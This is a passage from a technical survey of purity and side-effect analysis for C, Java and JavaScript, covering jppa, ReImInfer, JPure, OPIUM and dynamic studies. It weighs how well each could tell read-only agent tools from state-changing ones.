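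Programmers write some of these attributes by hand, and the compilers infer many more. Much like the 1988 algorithm, the compilers work through the call graph from callees to callers and treat each group of mutually recursive functions as a unit. If no function in a group writes memory or calls an outside function that does, the compilers can mark the whole group read-only.

When a library function's code isn't visible and its declaration has no attribute, the compiler falls back on assuming that a call may read or write any memory the function could reach. This excludes only variables whose address never leaves the caller. The compilers have built-in knowledge of common library functions such as `strlen`, so they don't need this assumption for them. They also accept attributes in a library's header files without checking them against the library's code. If a header wrongly declares a function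 that appends to a file as `pure`, GCC may merge two calls into one or remove a call whose result goes unused, and lines will be missing from the file. Even when LLVM can see a function's body, it doesn't infer attributes from it if the linker may later substitute another version of the function.

These attributes would rarely separate read-only tools from state-changing ones. A C version of `get_report` would open a file, read it and append to a log, all through library functions, so the compiler would not mark it read-only. Removing the log would not change this, because `read` fills a buffer in the program's memory and moves the position in the file, so it isn't `pure` either. Such a conservative analysis is unlikely to miss an effect, but it puts nearly every tool that touches a file or a network in the same class as `purge`. Optimisation doesn't require a finer distinction, because the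 compiler must leave a call in place whether it prints a line or deletes a directory.

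## Pointer-based purity analysis for Java

Java programs constantly create short-lived objects. Even a loop over a list usually creates an iterator, an object that holds the current position and changes at every step. Early purity checkers for Java rejected any method with such a loop because they accepted only methods that wrote to no object and called no impure method.

*Purity and Side Effect Analysis for Java Programs* (Sălcianu and Rinard, 2005) loosened the requirement by defining a method as pure if it mutates no location that existed in the program state just before the call. A pure method may change objects that it creates and may return them. "Pure" in this sense means free of memory effects, and the result may still depend on what the method reads. The Java Modeling Language, a notation for specifying Java code, uses the same definition, and later type-based tools such as ReImInfer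 adopted it. To apply this definition, an analysis has to tell new objects from old ones at every write, which requires pointer analysis.

### The points-to graph

For each point in a method, the analysis builds a points-to graph, whose nodes stand for objects and whose edges stand for references between them. Each edge carries the name of the field that holds the reference. There are three main kinds of node:

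- An inside node stands for all the objects that one `new` statement creates during the current call.
- A parameter node stands for the object that the caller passes as an argument.
- A load node stands for whatever one statement reads from an object that code outside the method can also reach. It is a placeholder, because the answer depends on the caller.

An inside edge is a reference the method creates. An outside edge, which always ends in a load node, is a reference the method reads from an object that is reachable from outside the method.

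Escape analysis identifies which objects other code can reach. An object escapes if a chain of references leads to it from a parameter, a returned object, a static field (Java's global variable), a started thread or an argument of a call that the analysis can't follow. All other objects are captured. If a method reads a field of a captured object, only that method and its callees can have stored anything there, so the inside edges cover every value the field can hold. If the object escapes, the field may hold an object that the analysis hasn't encountered, which it represents with a load node.

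The analysis builds the graph statement by statement. *A Combined Pointer and Purity Analysis for Java Programs* (Sălcianu and Rinard, 2004) gives the full rules. W is the set of modified abstract fields, each a pair (n, f) of a node and a field name.

| Statement | Change to the graph | Added to W |
|---|---|---|
| `v = new C` | `v` refers to this statement's inside node | nothing |
| `v1 = v2` | `v1` refers to the same nodes as `v2` | nothing |
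| `v1.f = v2` | inside edges labelled f from the nodes of `v1` to those of `v2` | (n, f) for each node n of `v1` that is not an inside node |
| `v1 = v2.f` | `v1` refers to the targets of the inside edges; where `v2` escapes, also to a load node, with an outside edge to it | nothing |
| `C.f = v` | the nodes of `v` escape to the whole program | (global node, f) |
| call to code that the analysis can't read | the arguments escape to the whole program | nothing |

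When a statement assigns to a variable, the analysis replaces the variable's old targets. An assignment to a field only adds new targets, because one node may stand for many objects and the statement changes just one of them.

### From callee to caller

The analysis works upwards from the methods that call no others, normally visiting each method once. The summary of a method is its graph at the end of the body together with its W. When a method m calls q, three rules determine which nodes in m each parameter or load node of q may stand for:

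1. A parameter node stands for every node that the argument may refer to.
2. Suppose q reads field f of node a and gets load node b, and a may stand for the caller's node c. If the caller has stored a reference to d in field f of c, then b may stand for d.
3. Suppose q reads field f of a and gets b, and q itself also stores a reference to d in field f of c. If a and c may be the same object in this particular caller, then b may stand for d and for anything d stands for.

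The analysis applies the rules until they yield nothing new. Rule 3 handles aliases, which the summary of q does not resolve. The 1999 analysis by Whaley and Rinard, on which this one builds, lacked this rule. Sălcianu discovered the need for it while writing a correctness proof for his master's thesis.

Next, the analysis copies q's edges into m's graph under the caller's names. For every (n, f) in W(q) and every node n′ that n may stand for, it adds (n′, f) to W(m), unless n′ is an inside node. This exception lets a pure method call an impure one. The mod/ref equations for Fortran similarly dropped a callee's local variables, but this analysis drops heap objects, which may outlive the call.

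The analysis creates a separate mapping for each call site, so when two callers pass different objects to a shared helper, it keeps the writes from each call separate. It still ignores branch conditions, so it would raise the same false alarm as the simpler methods on a Java version of `get_settings`.

### A worked example

The list classes below follow an example of Sălcianu and Rinard's. The method `reversed` goes through one list with an iterator and builds another:

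```java
class Cell {
    Object data; Cell next;
    Cell(Object d, Cell n) { data = d; next = n; }
}
class List {
    Cell head;
    void add(Object e) { head = new Cell(e, head); }
    ListItr iterator() { return new ListItr(head); }
}
class ListItr {
    Cell cell;
    ListItr(Cell c) { cell = c; }
    boolean hasNext() { return cell != null; }
    Object next() {
        Cell c = cell;
        cell = c.next;
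        return c.data;
    }
}

static List reversed(List src) {
    List out = new List();
    ListItr it = src.iterator();
    while (it.hasNext())
        out.add(it.next());
    return out;
}
```

The summaries of the callees come first. `New` and `It` are inside nodes, while `old`, `first`, `current`, `later` and `elem` are load nodes.

| Method | Outside edges | Inside edges | W |
|---|---|---|---|
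| `add` | this.head → old | this.head → New, New.data → e, New.next → old | (this, head) |
| `iterator` | this.head → first | It.cell → first | none |
| `next` | this.cell → current, current.next → later, current.data → elem | this.cell → later | (this, cell) |

Both `add` and `next` are impure. The `Cell` constructor also writes two fields, but in `add` those writes are to `New`, so they don't appear in the table.

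In `reversed`, let `Src` be the parameter node and `Out` the inside node for the new list. The call to `iterator` adds the outside edge `Src.head → first` and the inside edge `It.cell → first`. When the loop first calls `next`, `this` stands for `It`. `next` reads `It.cell`, where the caller has stored `first`, so by rule 2 `current` stands for `first`. The graph gains the outside edges `first.next → later` and `first.data → elem`. The write `(this, cell)` becomes `(It, cell)`, and the analysis drops it because the iterator is new. The call to `add` writes `(Out, head)`, which the analysis also drops because the list is new.

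On the second pass, `It.cell` may hold `first` or `later`, so the graph gains `later.next → later` and `later.data → elem`. The loop from `later` to itself represents the rest of the list, whatever its length. A third pass adds nothing, so the analysis stops.

The purity test uses the final graph. Let A be the set of parameter nodes and all nodes that outside edges lead to from them. The method is pure if and only if, for every node n in A,

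1. n does not escape to the whole program, and
2. W contains no pair (n, f), for any field f.

For `reversed`, A is {Src, first, later, elem} and W is empty. Nothing in A reaches a static field, a thread or an unreadable call, so the method is pure.

### Partial results for impure methods

When a method fails the test, the analysis can still narrow down what the method may have changed. A parameter is read-only if the method mutates no object reachable from it. It is safe if the method also creates no new path to those objects that the caller can see. In `add`, the parameter `e` is read-only but not safe, because the list now refers to it. In `reversed`, `src` is also read-only but not safe, because the new list shares its elements, so changing an element through one list changes it in the other.

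The analysis can wrongly report a parameter as read-only. Sălcianu's doctoral thesis, *Pointer Analysis for Java Programs* (2006), gives the example of a method with three parameters that stores `p0` in `p1.f`, then reads `p2.f` and changes the object it finds there. If the caller passes the same object as `p1` and `p2`, the method changes `p0`, but the analysis still reports `p0` as read-only. Sălcianu kept the unsound version because a stricter rule would also reject the parameter of an ordinary setter method, and he recommends the read-only results only for understanding and debugging programs.

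The third kind of report is a regular expression over field names. One of Sălcianu and Rinard's examples, `flipAll`, swaps the coordinates of every point in a list, and the analysis reports that it may change

`list.head.next*.data.(x|y)`

That is, the call may have changed any `x` or `y` reached from the parameter `list` by following `head`, then `next` any number of times, then `data`. To get the expression, the analysis treats the outside edges as the transitions of a finite automaton, with the parameters as starting points and the fields in W as the last step. No cell of the list matches the expression, so a list that had elements before the call still has them afterwards. If a method both reads and creates references in the same field, the expression might describe paths that didn't exist before the call, so the analysis instead uses an expression that covers everything reachable from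 the parameters.

Such an expression could help someone who reviews tools by hand. For example, if a server's database library represents table rows as objects, the expression might show which column the next commit will overwrite.

### Files and native code

The 2005 definition covers only memory effects, so a method that writes a file or has any other external effect is still pure if it does not modify the program's existing objects.

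Under the rules in the 2004 report, a method that changes state can pass the purity test. Java reaches the operating system through native methods, which aren't written in Java and which the analysis can't read. A call to one adds nothing to W and only makes its arguments escape. Suppose a static method takes no parameters and passes the constant `"report.txt"` to a native delete routine. It has no parameter nodes, so A is empty and the method passes. If the caller supplies the file name instead, the parameter node escapes to the native code and the method fails. That result is right for an operator, but the method fails only because the native code might have altered the string. As printed, the test also passes a method that only assigns to a static field, because the write is recorded in W under the global node, which is never in A.

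Sălcianu's thesis closes both gaps. It requires a pure method to perform no input or output and to mutate no static field or existing object. The test is also simpler, requiring that W be empty and that the method not reach any call the analysis can't read. Soot, a framework for analysing Java code, includes its own version of the analysis with a similar correction. According to its documentation, this version treats every unreadable call as mutating an imaginary field named "outside-world", which covers static fields and the input and output of native methods.

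These stricter rules flag the file deletion, but they put reading a file in the same class, as GCC's `pure` does. A library model for each native method avoids this. Sălcianu wrote summaries by hand for several common native methods, including the `open`, `read`, `skip` and `close` methods of Java's `FileInputStream`. Most of these summaries are empty graphs. The analysis uses the summary in place of native code it can't read, so a method that reads a file can pass the test even though the thesis's definition rules out input. That result is better for an operator, but it comes from the choice of which native methods to model.

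The definition also flags methods that an operator doesn't need to be warned about, as with `add_total`. A Java version of `get_report` would count as impure even if it wrote no log, because it would fill a cache in a static field.

### Assumptions about the rest of the program

The analysis needs the whole program to find the possible targets of each call. The implementation builds its call graph beforehand with Rapid Type Analysis, which includes every subclass of the declared type that the program may instantiate. It can't find classes that the program loads by a computed name or that native code creates, so the user has to list them.

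Sălcianu and Rinard's implementation assumes that `toString`, `equals`, `hashCode` and `compareTo` are free of side effects in every class. It needs this assumption because Java's library calls `toString` on objects of unknown class, so the call graph links that one call to every `toString` method in the program, and dozens or even hundreds of methods appear to be mutually recursive. Some of the four methods do have side effects. Java's `String` class, for example, saves its hash code after computing it. Sălcianu and Rinard checked the reported mutations by hand and found that all of them were caching, but they acknowledge that they gave up soundness here to analyse code that uses the real library.

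The released tool, jppa, comes with a modified copy of the Java library in which Sălcianu removed the caches from common methods. To save time, jppa treats several large library methods, such as those for time zones, as unreadable. This can cause false alarms, but it doesn't make the test miss writes if the test counts unreadable calls as impure.

### How many methods pass

Sălcianu and Rinard first tried their analysis on `repOk` methods, which check whether a data structure is internally consistent and should be pure. Korat, a test-case generator, relies on these methods. They fill temporary sets and lists as they run, so the older checkers would have rejected them. The analysis found the `repOk` methods of all eight data structures pure, taking 3 to 9 seconds for each on a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4.

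They then ran it on the ten small programs in the Java Olden benchmark. Including library code, each program had 203 to 308 methods, and the analysis found 53% to 63% of them pure. Excluding library code, it found 31% to 89% of each program's methods pure. These figures count a constructor as pure if it changes only the object it is constructing.

For his thesis, Sălcianu ran a later version on twenty programs, six of which appear here:

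| Program | Methods | Bytecode instructions | Found pure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeAdd (sums the values in a tree) | 288 | 7,499 | 55% | 3.7 s |
| Perimeter (measures regions of an image) | 320 | 8,163 | 57% | 3.9 s |
| BH (simulates bodies under gravity) | 548 | 10,011 | 51% | 7.2 s |
| jess (expert system) | 1,373 | 33,057 | 50% | 19.8 s |
| JavaCUP (generates parsers) | 1,323 | 36,825 | 40% | 25.7 s |
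| javac (Java compiler) | 1,960 | 54,236 | 37% | 44.7 s |

These times are far better than the theoretical worst case, which grows with the tenth power of the size of the code. Mod/ref analysis for Fortran, by comparison, takes nearly linear time. The analysis stays fast mainly because it limits how often it revisits a group of mutually recursive methods. Without the limit, the underlying pointer analysis of javac, which normally takes less than a minute, hadn't finished after 24 hours.

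The share of pure methods is lower in the larger programs, but we can't tell why from the table. A compiler may change more of its data than a program that adds up a tree, or the analysis may lose precision as the code grows. To distinguish these explanations, we would need independent evidence of which methods actually have side effects.

### Dynamic purity studies

Running a program can provide evidence about which methods are pure. Dallmeier, in *Static vs. Dynamic Purity Analysis*, did this at Saarland University with a tool called JPURE. It rewrites a program's bytecode to record the start and end of each method, each new object and each write to a field or array. A method is impure if any call to it modifies, directly or through callees, an object that the call did not create. A method that runs at least once and never does this counts as pure. Pearce (2010), in *Modular Purity Analysis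 for Java*, describes a different tool with the same name, whose definition of purity also excludes input and output.

For comparison, Dallmeier used Sălcianu and Rinard's tool, which applies the same criterion statically. The main subject was AspectJ, a program of 75,000 lines with 630 test runs. The static tool classified 6,464 methods, and the tests executed about 65% of them. Of the executed methods that the tool had classified as impure, 35% never showed a side effect. A static analysis of this kind classifies a method as impure when it can't rule out a side effect, so Dallmeier's phrase "statically shown to be impure" is too strong.

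The true share of false alarms among those methods may be anywhere from zero to 35%. The 35% includes every false alarm among the executed methods, because tests can't show a side effect in a method that never changes an existing object. But it also includes any method with a real side effect that the tests never triggered.

In many of the disputed methods Dallmeier sampled, the write was in one branch of a conditional, or in a method that a call reaches only for objects of certain classes. Either could be a false alarm or a gap in the tests. Running more tests lowered the share only slightly, from 39% after one run to 35% after all 630. This suggests that many of the remaining methods are harmless in practice, though a regression suite may also keep exercising the same branches.

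JPURE's more important limitation for agent tools is that it records only writes to memory, so it classifies a method that only deletes a file as pure. If the static tool flags such a method because it reaches native code the tool cannot read, the method is counted in the 35% as an apparent false alarm, even though an operator would consider the warning correct. The bound also does not cover methods that never ran.

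Encouragingly, no method that the static tool had classified as pure changed an existing object at run time in any of the experiments. Livshits and colleagues asked for this kind of check, and the static tool passed it for memory effects in the code that ran.

Run-time figures also depend on the definition of purity. *Dynamic Purity Analysis for Java Programs* (Xu, Pickett and Verbrugge, 2007) measured purity under several definitions, from strong to weak. Dallmeier notes that they chose these definitions with memoisation in mind and did not evaluate the precision of their approach. Memoisation stores a method's result and reuses it when the method is called again with the same arguments, which is safe only if the result depends on nothing else that can change. That condition is unnecessary for a permission prompt, and it would make a weather lookup impure, as Bao and Rompf's strict definition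 does.

Monitoring a program as it runs slows it down. Under JPURE, AspectJ took 4.3 times as long to run, and one small sorting benchmark took 625 times as long. With agent tools, a test that triggers a deletion really deletes something, so the tests need a sandbox with copies of the files and databases the tools use.

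## Type-based and graded purity inference for Java

Sălcianu's tool jppa analyses only the methods reachable from a program's `main` method. A library has no `main`, and a tool server often has a similar problem. Its framework looks up the requested tool's name in a table and calls the function stored there, so no ordinary call leads from `main` to the tool. Someone could write an artificial `main` that calls every tool, but the analysis would still have to process all the library code the tools depend on.

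In *ReIm & ReImInfer*, Huang, Milanova and colleagues (2012) describe running into this problem when they needed purity results for other research. They could not use jppa on tinySQL, a database library without a `main`. jppa also crashed on an HTML parser and covered 3,790 of 4,734 methods in the Eclipse editor's Java compiler. Their tool, ReImInfer, builds no points-to graph and needs no `main`. It infers a type for every reference in whatever classes the user supplies, then derives each method's purity from those types. As in Sălcianu and Rinard's work, a method is pure if it changes no object that existed before the call.

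### Three qualifiers

ReImInfer adds one of three qualifiers to the Java type of each variable, field, parameter and return value:

- `mutable`: code may change the object through this reference.
- `readonly`: no code may use this reference to change the object or anything reachable from it.
- `polyread`: the method makes no change through this reference, but its caller may do so after the method returns.

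A `readonly` reference doesn't freeze the object, because other code may hold a `mutable` reference to it. The qualifiers have an order,

mutable <: polyread <: readonly,

and code may assign a reference only to a variable with the same qualifier or one further to the right. A `readonly` reference can therefore never become `mutable`. This takes the place of alias tracking: if a method changes an object through `z`, the variable that `z` got its value from must be `mutable` too, and so on back to a parameter or a `new` statement.

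The meaning of `polyread` depends on where the reference is used. Write q ▷ r for the qualifier r as seen from a context with qualifier q:

q ▷ mutable = mutable

q ▷ readonly = readonly

q ▷ polyread = q

When code reads a field `y.f`, the context is the qualifier of `y`. In a call `x = y.m(z)`, it is the qualifier of `x`, the variable that receives the result. Each kind of statement then imposes conditions, in which a name stands for its qualifier, and `this`, `p` and `ret` are the receiver, parameter and return value of `m`:

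| Statement | Conditions |
|---|---|
| `x = y` | y <: x |
| `x.f = y` | x = mutable, and y <: x ▷ f |
| `x = y.f` | y ▷ f <: x |
| `x = y.m(z)` | y <: x ▷ this, z <: x ▷ p, and x ▷ ret <: x |

### A getter and a setter

The class below has a getter, a setter and two methods that use the getter:

```java
class Customer {
    Address address;
    Address getAddress() { return this.address; }
    void setAddress(Address a) { this.address = a; }
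    int readZip() { Address r = this.getAddress(); return r.zip; }
    void fixZip(int z) { Address w = this.getAddress(); w.zip = z; }
}
```

ReImInfer starts by allowing any of the three qualifiers for each variable and parameter, but only `readonly` or `polyread` for fields and return values. It then goes through the statements repeatedly and removes each qualifier that cannot satisfy the conditions.

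1. `fixZip` writes to `w.zip`, so `w` is `mutable`.
2. `w` receives the result of `getAddress`, so the call requires mutable ▷ ret <: mutable. `readonly` fails this condition, which leaves `polyread` for the return value.
3. `getAddress` returns `this.address`, so this ▷ address <: polyread. The field must be `polyread`, and `this` may be `polyread` or `mutable`.
4. In `fixZip`, the call also requires this <: mutable ▷ polyread, which equals `mutable`. Its `this` is therefore `mutable`.
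5. In `readZip`, nothing prevents `r` from being `readonly`. Seen from there, `polyread` becomes `readonly`, and the `this` of `readZip` can be `readonly` too.
6. `setAddress` writes a field of `this`, so its `this` is `mutable`. Its parameter must satisfy a <: mutable ▷ polyread, so `a` is also `mutable`.

Once no more qualifiers can be removed, ReImInfer picks the rightmost remaining one for each reference, which makes `this` in `getAddress` `polyread`. A method is pure if neither `this` nor any other parameter is `mutable` and the method changes nothing through a static field. ReImInfer tracks changes through static fields with one extra qualifier per method. By this test, `getAddress` and `readZip` are pure, while `setAddress` and `fixZip` are not. Without `polyread`, `fixZip` would force the return value of `getAddress` to be `mutable`, and both `getAddress` and `readZip` would be classified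 as impure.

The setter never changes the address in `a`, but other code may later do so through the customer. Sălcianu decided against this kind of strict rule, but it gives the right answer for his three-parameter method. The strictness doesn't affect the purity result here, since the setter is impure anyway.

Each pass over the program must delete at least one qualifier, and n references have at most 3n qualifiers in total. The worst-case time therefore grows with the square of the program's size, compared with the tenth power for Sălcianu's analysis.

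ReImInfer saves this time partly by giving each field one qualifier for all objects of its class, which can cause false alarms. For example, if an unrelated method changes an element it got from a list iterator, the fields `data`, `cell` and `head` all become `polyread`. The iterator's constructor stores the list's first cell in a new, mutable object, so `iterator` now requires a `mutable` list. As a result, `reversed`, the list method from the previous section, fails although it changes nothing.

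Huang and colleagues had the same problem with an older kind of Java iterator. They now treat a private field that only one instance method uses as a local variable. This removes the false alarm for the container, but the analysis then misses memory effects in four `nextElement` methods in their tests, labeling them pure even though each moves an existing iterator forward.

### Programs, times and earlier tools

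Huang and colleagues ran ReImInfer on 13 programs and libraries with 766,000 lines in total, and it found 42% of the 27,086 methods pure. Six of them appear here, with times that include a separate check of the inferred types:

| Program | Lines | Methods | Found pure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java Olden (ten small programs) | 6,223 | 326 | 54% | 5.7 s |
| tinySQL (database library) | 31,980 | 1,597 | 60% | 15.1 s |
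| `java.util` (standard library) | 59,960 | 2,724 | 40% | 24.5 s |
| htmlparser (HTML library) | 62,627 | 1,698 | 38% | 16.9 s |
| ejc (Eclipse's Java compiler) | 110,822 | 4,734 | 37% | 66.2 s |
| xalan (XML library) | 348,229 | 10,386 | 39% | 81.1 s |

On Java Olden, ReImInfer found 175 methods pure and jppa found 125. Most of the gap has little to do with the two techniques. Of the 59 methods on which the tools disagreed, 38 were constructors that jppa should have reported as pure by its own definition, and nine were methods it never reached. Another four disagreements came from jppa's assumptions about unknown library methods. For example, it reported `median` as pure, although that method creates a `Random` object, whose constructor changes a static field. In `loadTree`, jppa missed a change to an existing object. ReImInfer reported both methods as impure.

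The type-based method is imprecise when a subclass overrides a pure method with an impure version. The type system lets an override change only what the original may change, so one impure override makes the original impure for every caller. In a comparison on four randomly chosen classes of ejc, jppa classified six of the 163 methods as pure and ReImInfer classified the same six as impure, each time because of such an override. Huang and colleagues call this imprecision insurmountable.

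*Definite Reference Mutability* (Milanova, 2018) later estimated how often the qualifiers are too conservative. About 86.5% of the references that might be mutable were definitely mutable, so approximation can explain at most 13.5%. These figures count references rather than methods, and a single wrong parameter is enough to get a method classified as impure.

For agent tools, the treatment of library code matters more than any of these differences. In the experiments, ReImInfer used its own results for `java.lang` and `java.util` and assumed that all other library methods leave static fields unchanged. Under that assumption, a method that creates a `Path` object for `report.txt` and passes it to `Files.delete` is pure, because the only object the call could modify is the new `Path`. *ReImInfer* (Huang and Milanova, 2012), a shorter paper on the released tool, describes a safer default, in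 which the tool assumes that all of a library's methods are impure if it lacks the library's source code. The tool then classifies the method that deletes the file as impure, but it does the same for any method that reads a file. Users can analyse a library once and supply the list of its pure methods when they analyse the code that calls it.

### Pearce's modular checker

*JPure* (Pearce, 2011) takes modularity further by checking each method on its own. Programmers mark methods with `@Pure`, and any method that overrides one of these must be `@Pure` too. The early checkers rejected loops that use an iterator. To accept them, JPure also records whether a method returns a newly created object (freshness) and whether it changes only state belonging to its own object (locality). If `iterator` returns a fresh object and `next` changes only that object's local state, a method that loops over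 a list can pass. An inference engine adds the annotations to existing code. The checker uses only a method's body and the annotations on the methods it calls, so after a library update it needs to recheck only methods whose code or annotations changed and methods that call one whose annotations changed. In tests by Huang and colleagues, JPure found fewer pure methods than ReImInfer on all nine Olden programs it could compile, and it failed on the larger programs they tried. Part of the gap arises because the two tools define constructor purity differently, which accounts for 29 of their 60 disagreements.

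### Grades of purity

In *A Unified Lattice Model and Framework for Purity Analyses*, a 2019 summary of their 2018 paper, Helm, Kübler and colleagues point out that researchers use terms such as "pure" and "side-effect free" inconsistently. They replace the choice between pure and impure with a lattice, a partially ordered set of grades. Their tool, OPIUM, infers these grades for compiled Java code and is part of OPAL, an analysis framework from the Technical University of Darmstadt.

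OPAL's *Purity*, the current documentation, defines these grades:

| Grade | What a method may do |
|---|---|
| Compile-time pure | use its arguments and constants that are the same in every run |
| Pure | also use constants that differ between runs but stay fixed during one |
| Side-effect free | also read state that changes, but still change nothing |
| Contextually pure or side-effect free | also modify its own parameters |
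| Domain-specific pure or side-effect free | also perform exempted actions, such as logging |
| Impure | anything |

"Pure" here includes determinism, meaning that equal arguments must give equal results. A read-only tool doesn't have to be deterministic, so "side-effect free" is the grade that matches "read-only".

An operator can often accept the contextual grade too. A tool's arguments usually come from a request that the server has just decoded, so no other code has a reference to them and a tool like `add_total` can modify them safely. This isn't true if a parameter is a shared database session. According to OPAL's *OPIUM* page, the contextual grade now lists which parameters a method may modify, so an operator could check for this case.

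OPIUM also treats a method that reads its own object's mutable state as side-effect free. The drawback, according to a passage of the 2018 paper quoted in the issue-tracker entry *Improving the purity analysis*, is that a caller using such a method on an object of its own can no longer be pure. This doesn't affect read-only labels, because the caller can still be side-effect free.

The domain-specific grades exempt actions that some users want to ignore, such as logging or creating an exception. A component called a Rater identifies these actions, and the result records the reasons. A lookup that writes one log line could then be graded domain-specific side-effect free, with the logging on record for a reviewer. The Rater's rule determines how narrow the exemption is, so a rule covering every call to a logging library would also exempt calls that write to an audit table.

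OPAL separates methods that its analysis finds impure from methods that it labels impure because it lacks information. The second group is much like the answer "unknown" discussed earlier. As with jppa, even a plain file read needs a library model to get a better purity grade.

### Results for OPIUM

The 2018 analysis was more precise than ReImInfer and about as fast, according to Helm, Kübler and colleagues (2020), in *Modular Collaborative Program Analysis in OPAL*. OPIUM comes in three versions of increasing precision, which users can combine with supporting analyses. The 2020 paper gives counts for hsqldb, a database engine:

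| Version of OPIUM | Pure | Side-effect free | Other grades | Impure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3,679 | 0.13 s |
| Middle, with field analysis | 415 | 431 | 0 | 2,933 | 0.93 s |
| Most precise, with escape analysis | 363 | 536 | 245 | 2,635 | 2.40 s |
| Most precise, with escape and field analysis | 417 | 482 | 245 | 2,635 | 2.42 s |

The field analysis determines which fields never change. It moves 54 methods from side-effect free to pure, but the two grades total 899 methods with or without it. An operator who only wants read-only labels could therefore leave it out. The middle version already finds 846 methods in these two grades.

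Even the most precise version classifies 2,635 methods (70%) as impure. Many methods in a database engine do change state, and the counts don't show how many of these classifications are false alarms.

### Caches and observational purity

Under OPIUM's standard grades, a method that fills a cache in a static field is impure. It can still be observationally pure, which means that it may change existing memory as long as no caller can detect the change from the results of any call. Java's `String` class meets this condition when it saves a string's hash code, because the string's text never changes, so the saved value always equals a freshly computed one.

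A tool that caches outside data, by contrast, may not be observationally pure. Suppose it saves the text of each report it reads and returns the saved copy next time. If someone edits the file in between, the caller gets the old text and can detect the cache. The tool is still read-only by the definition used here if the cache is only in memory. A cache on disk is an external effect, and an operator would have to exempt it explicitly, as with logs.

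To prove observational purity, an analysis has to show that the saved value always equals what a new computation would return. A list of modified locations isn't enough to show this, because it doesn't describe the values stored there. Javari, an older type system for Java, leaves it to programmers to exclude cache fields from the read-only guarantee. ReImInfer has no annotation for such exclusions and, like jppa, treats `equals`, `hashCode`, `toString` and `compareTo` as observationally pure.

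Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't detect unintended changes in these methods. It does warn when a method changes static state but the library method it overrides does not. It gave this warning for 205 of 22,720 methods, mostly versions of `equals`, `hashCode` and `toString`. Exempting methods by name is risky for tools from an untrusted author, who can put a deletion in `toString`.

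### Assuming purity, or testing for it

Some programming tools don't use purity analysis. NullAway, a checker from Uber, warns about Java code that may use a null reference. As published in 2019, it assumed that all methods are pure. Once a program has checked that `order.getCustomer()` isn't null, NullAway treats the result of a second call as non-null too, even if another method has run in between. If the assumption is wrong, the checker can miss a crash. A tool classifier that made the same assumption would label every tool read-only.

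*Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) uses testing instead. Its system, Oca, has a language model propose invariants, which are conditions that should hold whenever a Java method starts or ends. Oca inserts these conditions into the program and runs the program's test suite to see which ones hold. A condition may call the program's own methods, and on average across 11 projects, 28% of the surviving conditions did. Such a call could change the state that the tests depend on.

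Arvan and colleagues would have preferred to prove each condition free of side effects, but they write, citing the 2018 OPIUM paper, that the available tools are so conservative that they reject most candidates. Oca first discards conditions that contain risky constructs, such as object creation or calls to `System.exit`. If a test then fails, Oca reruns it with different subsets of the conditions until it finds a set that causes the failure but would no longer do so if any single condition were removed. It disables that set and runs the tests again to confirm.

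This procedure under-approximates side effects, because Oca detects only those that make a test fail. Arvan and colleagues accept the risk that a missed effect may distort some of the inferred invariants. The risk is larger for an agent's tools, and test suites are especially weak at revealing external effects. Developers often replace the mail server or the payment service with a stand-in during tests, and an extra email sent to the stand-in may not make any test fail.

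## Function purity in JavaScript

In Java, an analysis can use declared types to limit which methods a call can reach, and a class keeps the same methods while the program runs. JavaScript has neither constraint. Its functions are values that code can store, copy and replace, and a call may pass any number of arguments to any function. Chakraborty, Olivares and colleagues (2022) point out in *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* that an analysis therefore can't match calls to functions even roughly, by type or number of parameters. It has to follow each function value from where it is created to where it is called.

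### What JavaScript hides from an analysis

A JavaScript object is a table that maps property names to values, and the values may be functions:

```js
const actions = { list: listNotes, remove: deleteNote };

actions.list();
actions[request.action](request.id);
```

The call to `actions.list` uses a fixed name, so the analysis only has to find out what that property holds. But some analyses save time by keeping one record per property name for the whole program, which makes an unrelated call such as `cache.remove(key)` also appear to reach `deleteNote`.

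The last line computes the property name at run time, so a sound analysis must assume that the call can reach every function in `actions`, including inherited ones such as `toString`. Writes through computed names are worse, because after `actions[name] = f` any property may hold `f`, and even `actions.list()` may call it. *Reducing Static Analysis Unsoundness with Approximate Interpretation* (Laursen, Xu and Møller, 2024) reports that analyses that make these assumptions lose so much precision that they can't handle large programs. Practical analyses mostly skip a read or write whose property name they can't determine. They then find no target for the call in the last line and miss the deletion.

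An object also inherits properties from another object, its prototype, and a program can change the prototype at any time:

```js
const store = Object.create(base);
base.touch = writeTimestamp;
store.touch(key);
```

`store` has no `touch` of its own, so the call uses the one in `base`. A sound analysis has to allow for every function that code may add to `base` or to objects further up the prototype chain, and for code that replaces the prototype. If a write to a property with an unknown name might change `Object.prototype`, from which nearly all objects inherit, then nearly every property read may return the new value. Practical analyses follow inheritance that the code sets up with fixed names and ignore changes they can't resolve.

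Reading a property can also run code:

```js
const session = {
  get user() {
    db.execute("UPDATE sessions SET seen = 1");
    return "Ana";
  }
};
const who = session.user;
```

The last line runs the getter, which updates a database, even though it looks like a plain read. A sound analysis must treat every property read or write as a possible call, because reads can run getters and writes can run setters. Implicit conversions can also hide calls. For example, `"Note: " + note` may run the `toString` method of `note`. Many practical analyses treat such expressions as if they ran no code.

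Strings can become code, and computed names can select whole files:

```js
const render = new Function("data", template);
const exporter = require("./exporters/" + format);
exporter.save(report);
```

`new Function` turns a string into code, so it poses the same problem as `eval`. Even *JSAI* (Kashyap, Dewey and colleagues, 2014), designed to be provably sound for the JavaScript of its day, leaves out `eval` and its relatives. `require` loads a module, which is normally one source file. If `format` is unknown, a sound analysis has to include every module the path could name, and a value containing `../` leads outside the `exporters` folder. A practical analysis follows only the names it can determine, so it can miss a whole module, including `save`.

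### Pure functions, observers and procedures

Nicolay, Noguera and colleagues (2015), in *Detecting function purity in JavaScript*, presented what they believe was the first purity analysis aimed at the language. It tracked only writes. Nicolay, Stiévenart and colleagues (2017), in *Purity Analysis for JavaScript through Abstract Interpretation*, extended it to reads and sorted functions into three classes:

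- A procedure changes, in at least one call, a variable or object that its caller can also reach.
- An observer changes nothing of that kind, but its result depends on outside state that changes between its calls.
- A pure function does neither.

Pure functions and observers together match OPIUM's "side-effect free" grade. As in most of the Java work, these categories cover only effects on memory, so deleting a file does not count as an effect unless someone adds a model for it.

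The analysis runs the program on an abstract machine, which is an interpreter that works with approximate values. Each state contains the expression being evaluated, an environment that maps variables to addresses, a store that maps addresses to values and objects, and a call stack. To keep the number of states finite, the machine represents every number as "some number" and every string as "some string". It also gives each `new` expression or object literal a single address, however many objects that code creates. If a condition could be either true or false, the machine explores both branches. It stops when it finds no new states.

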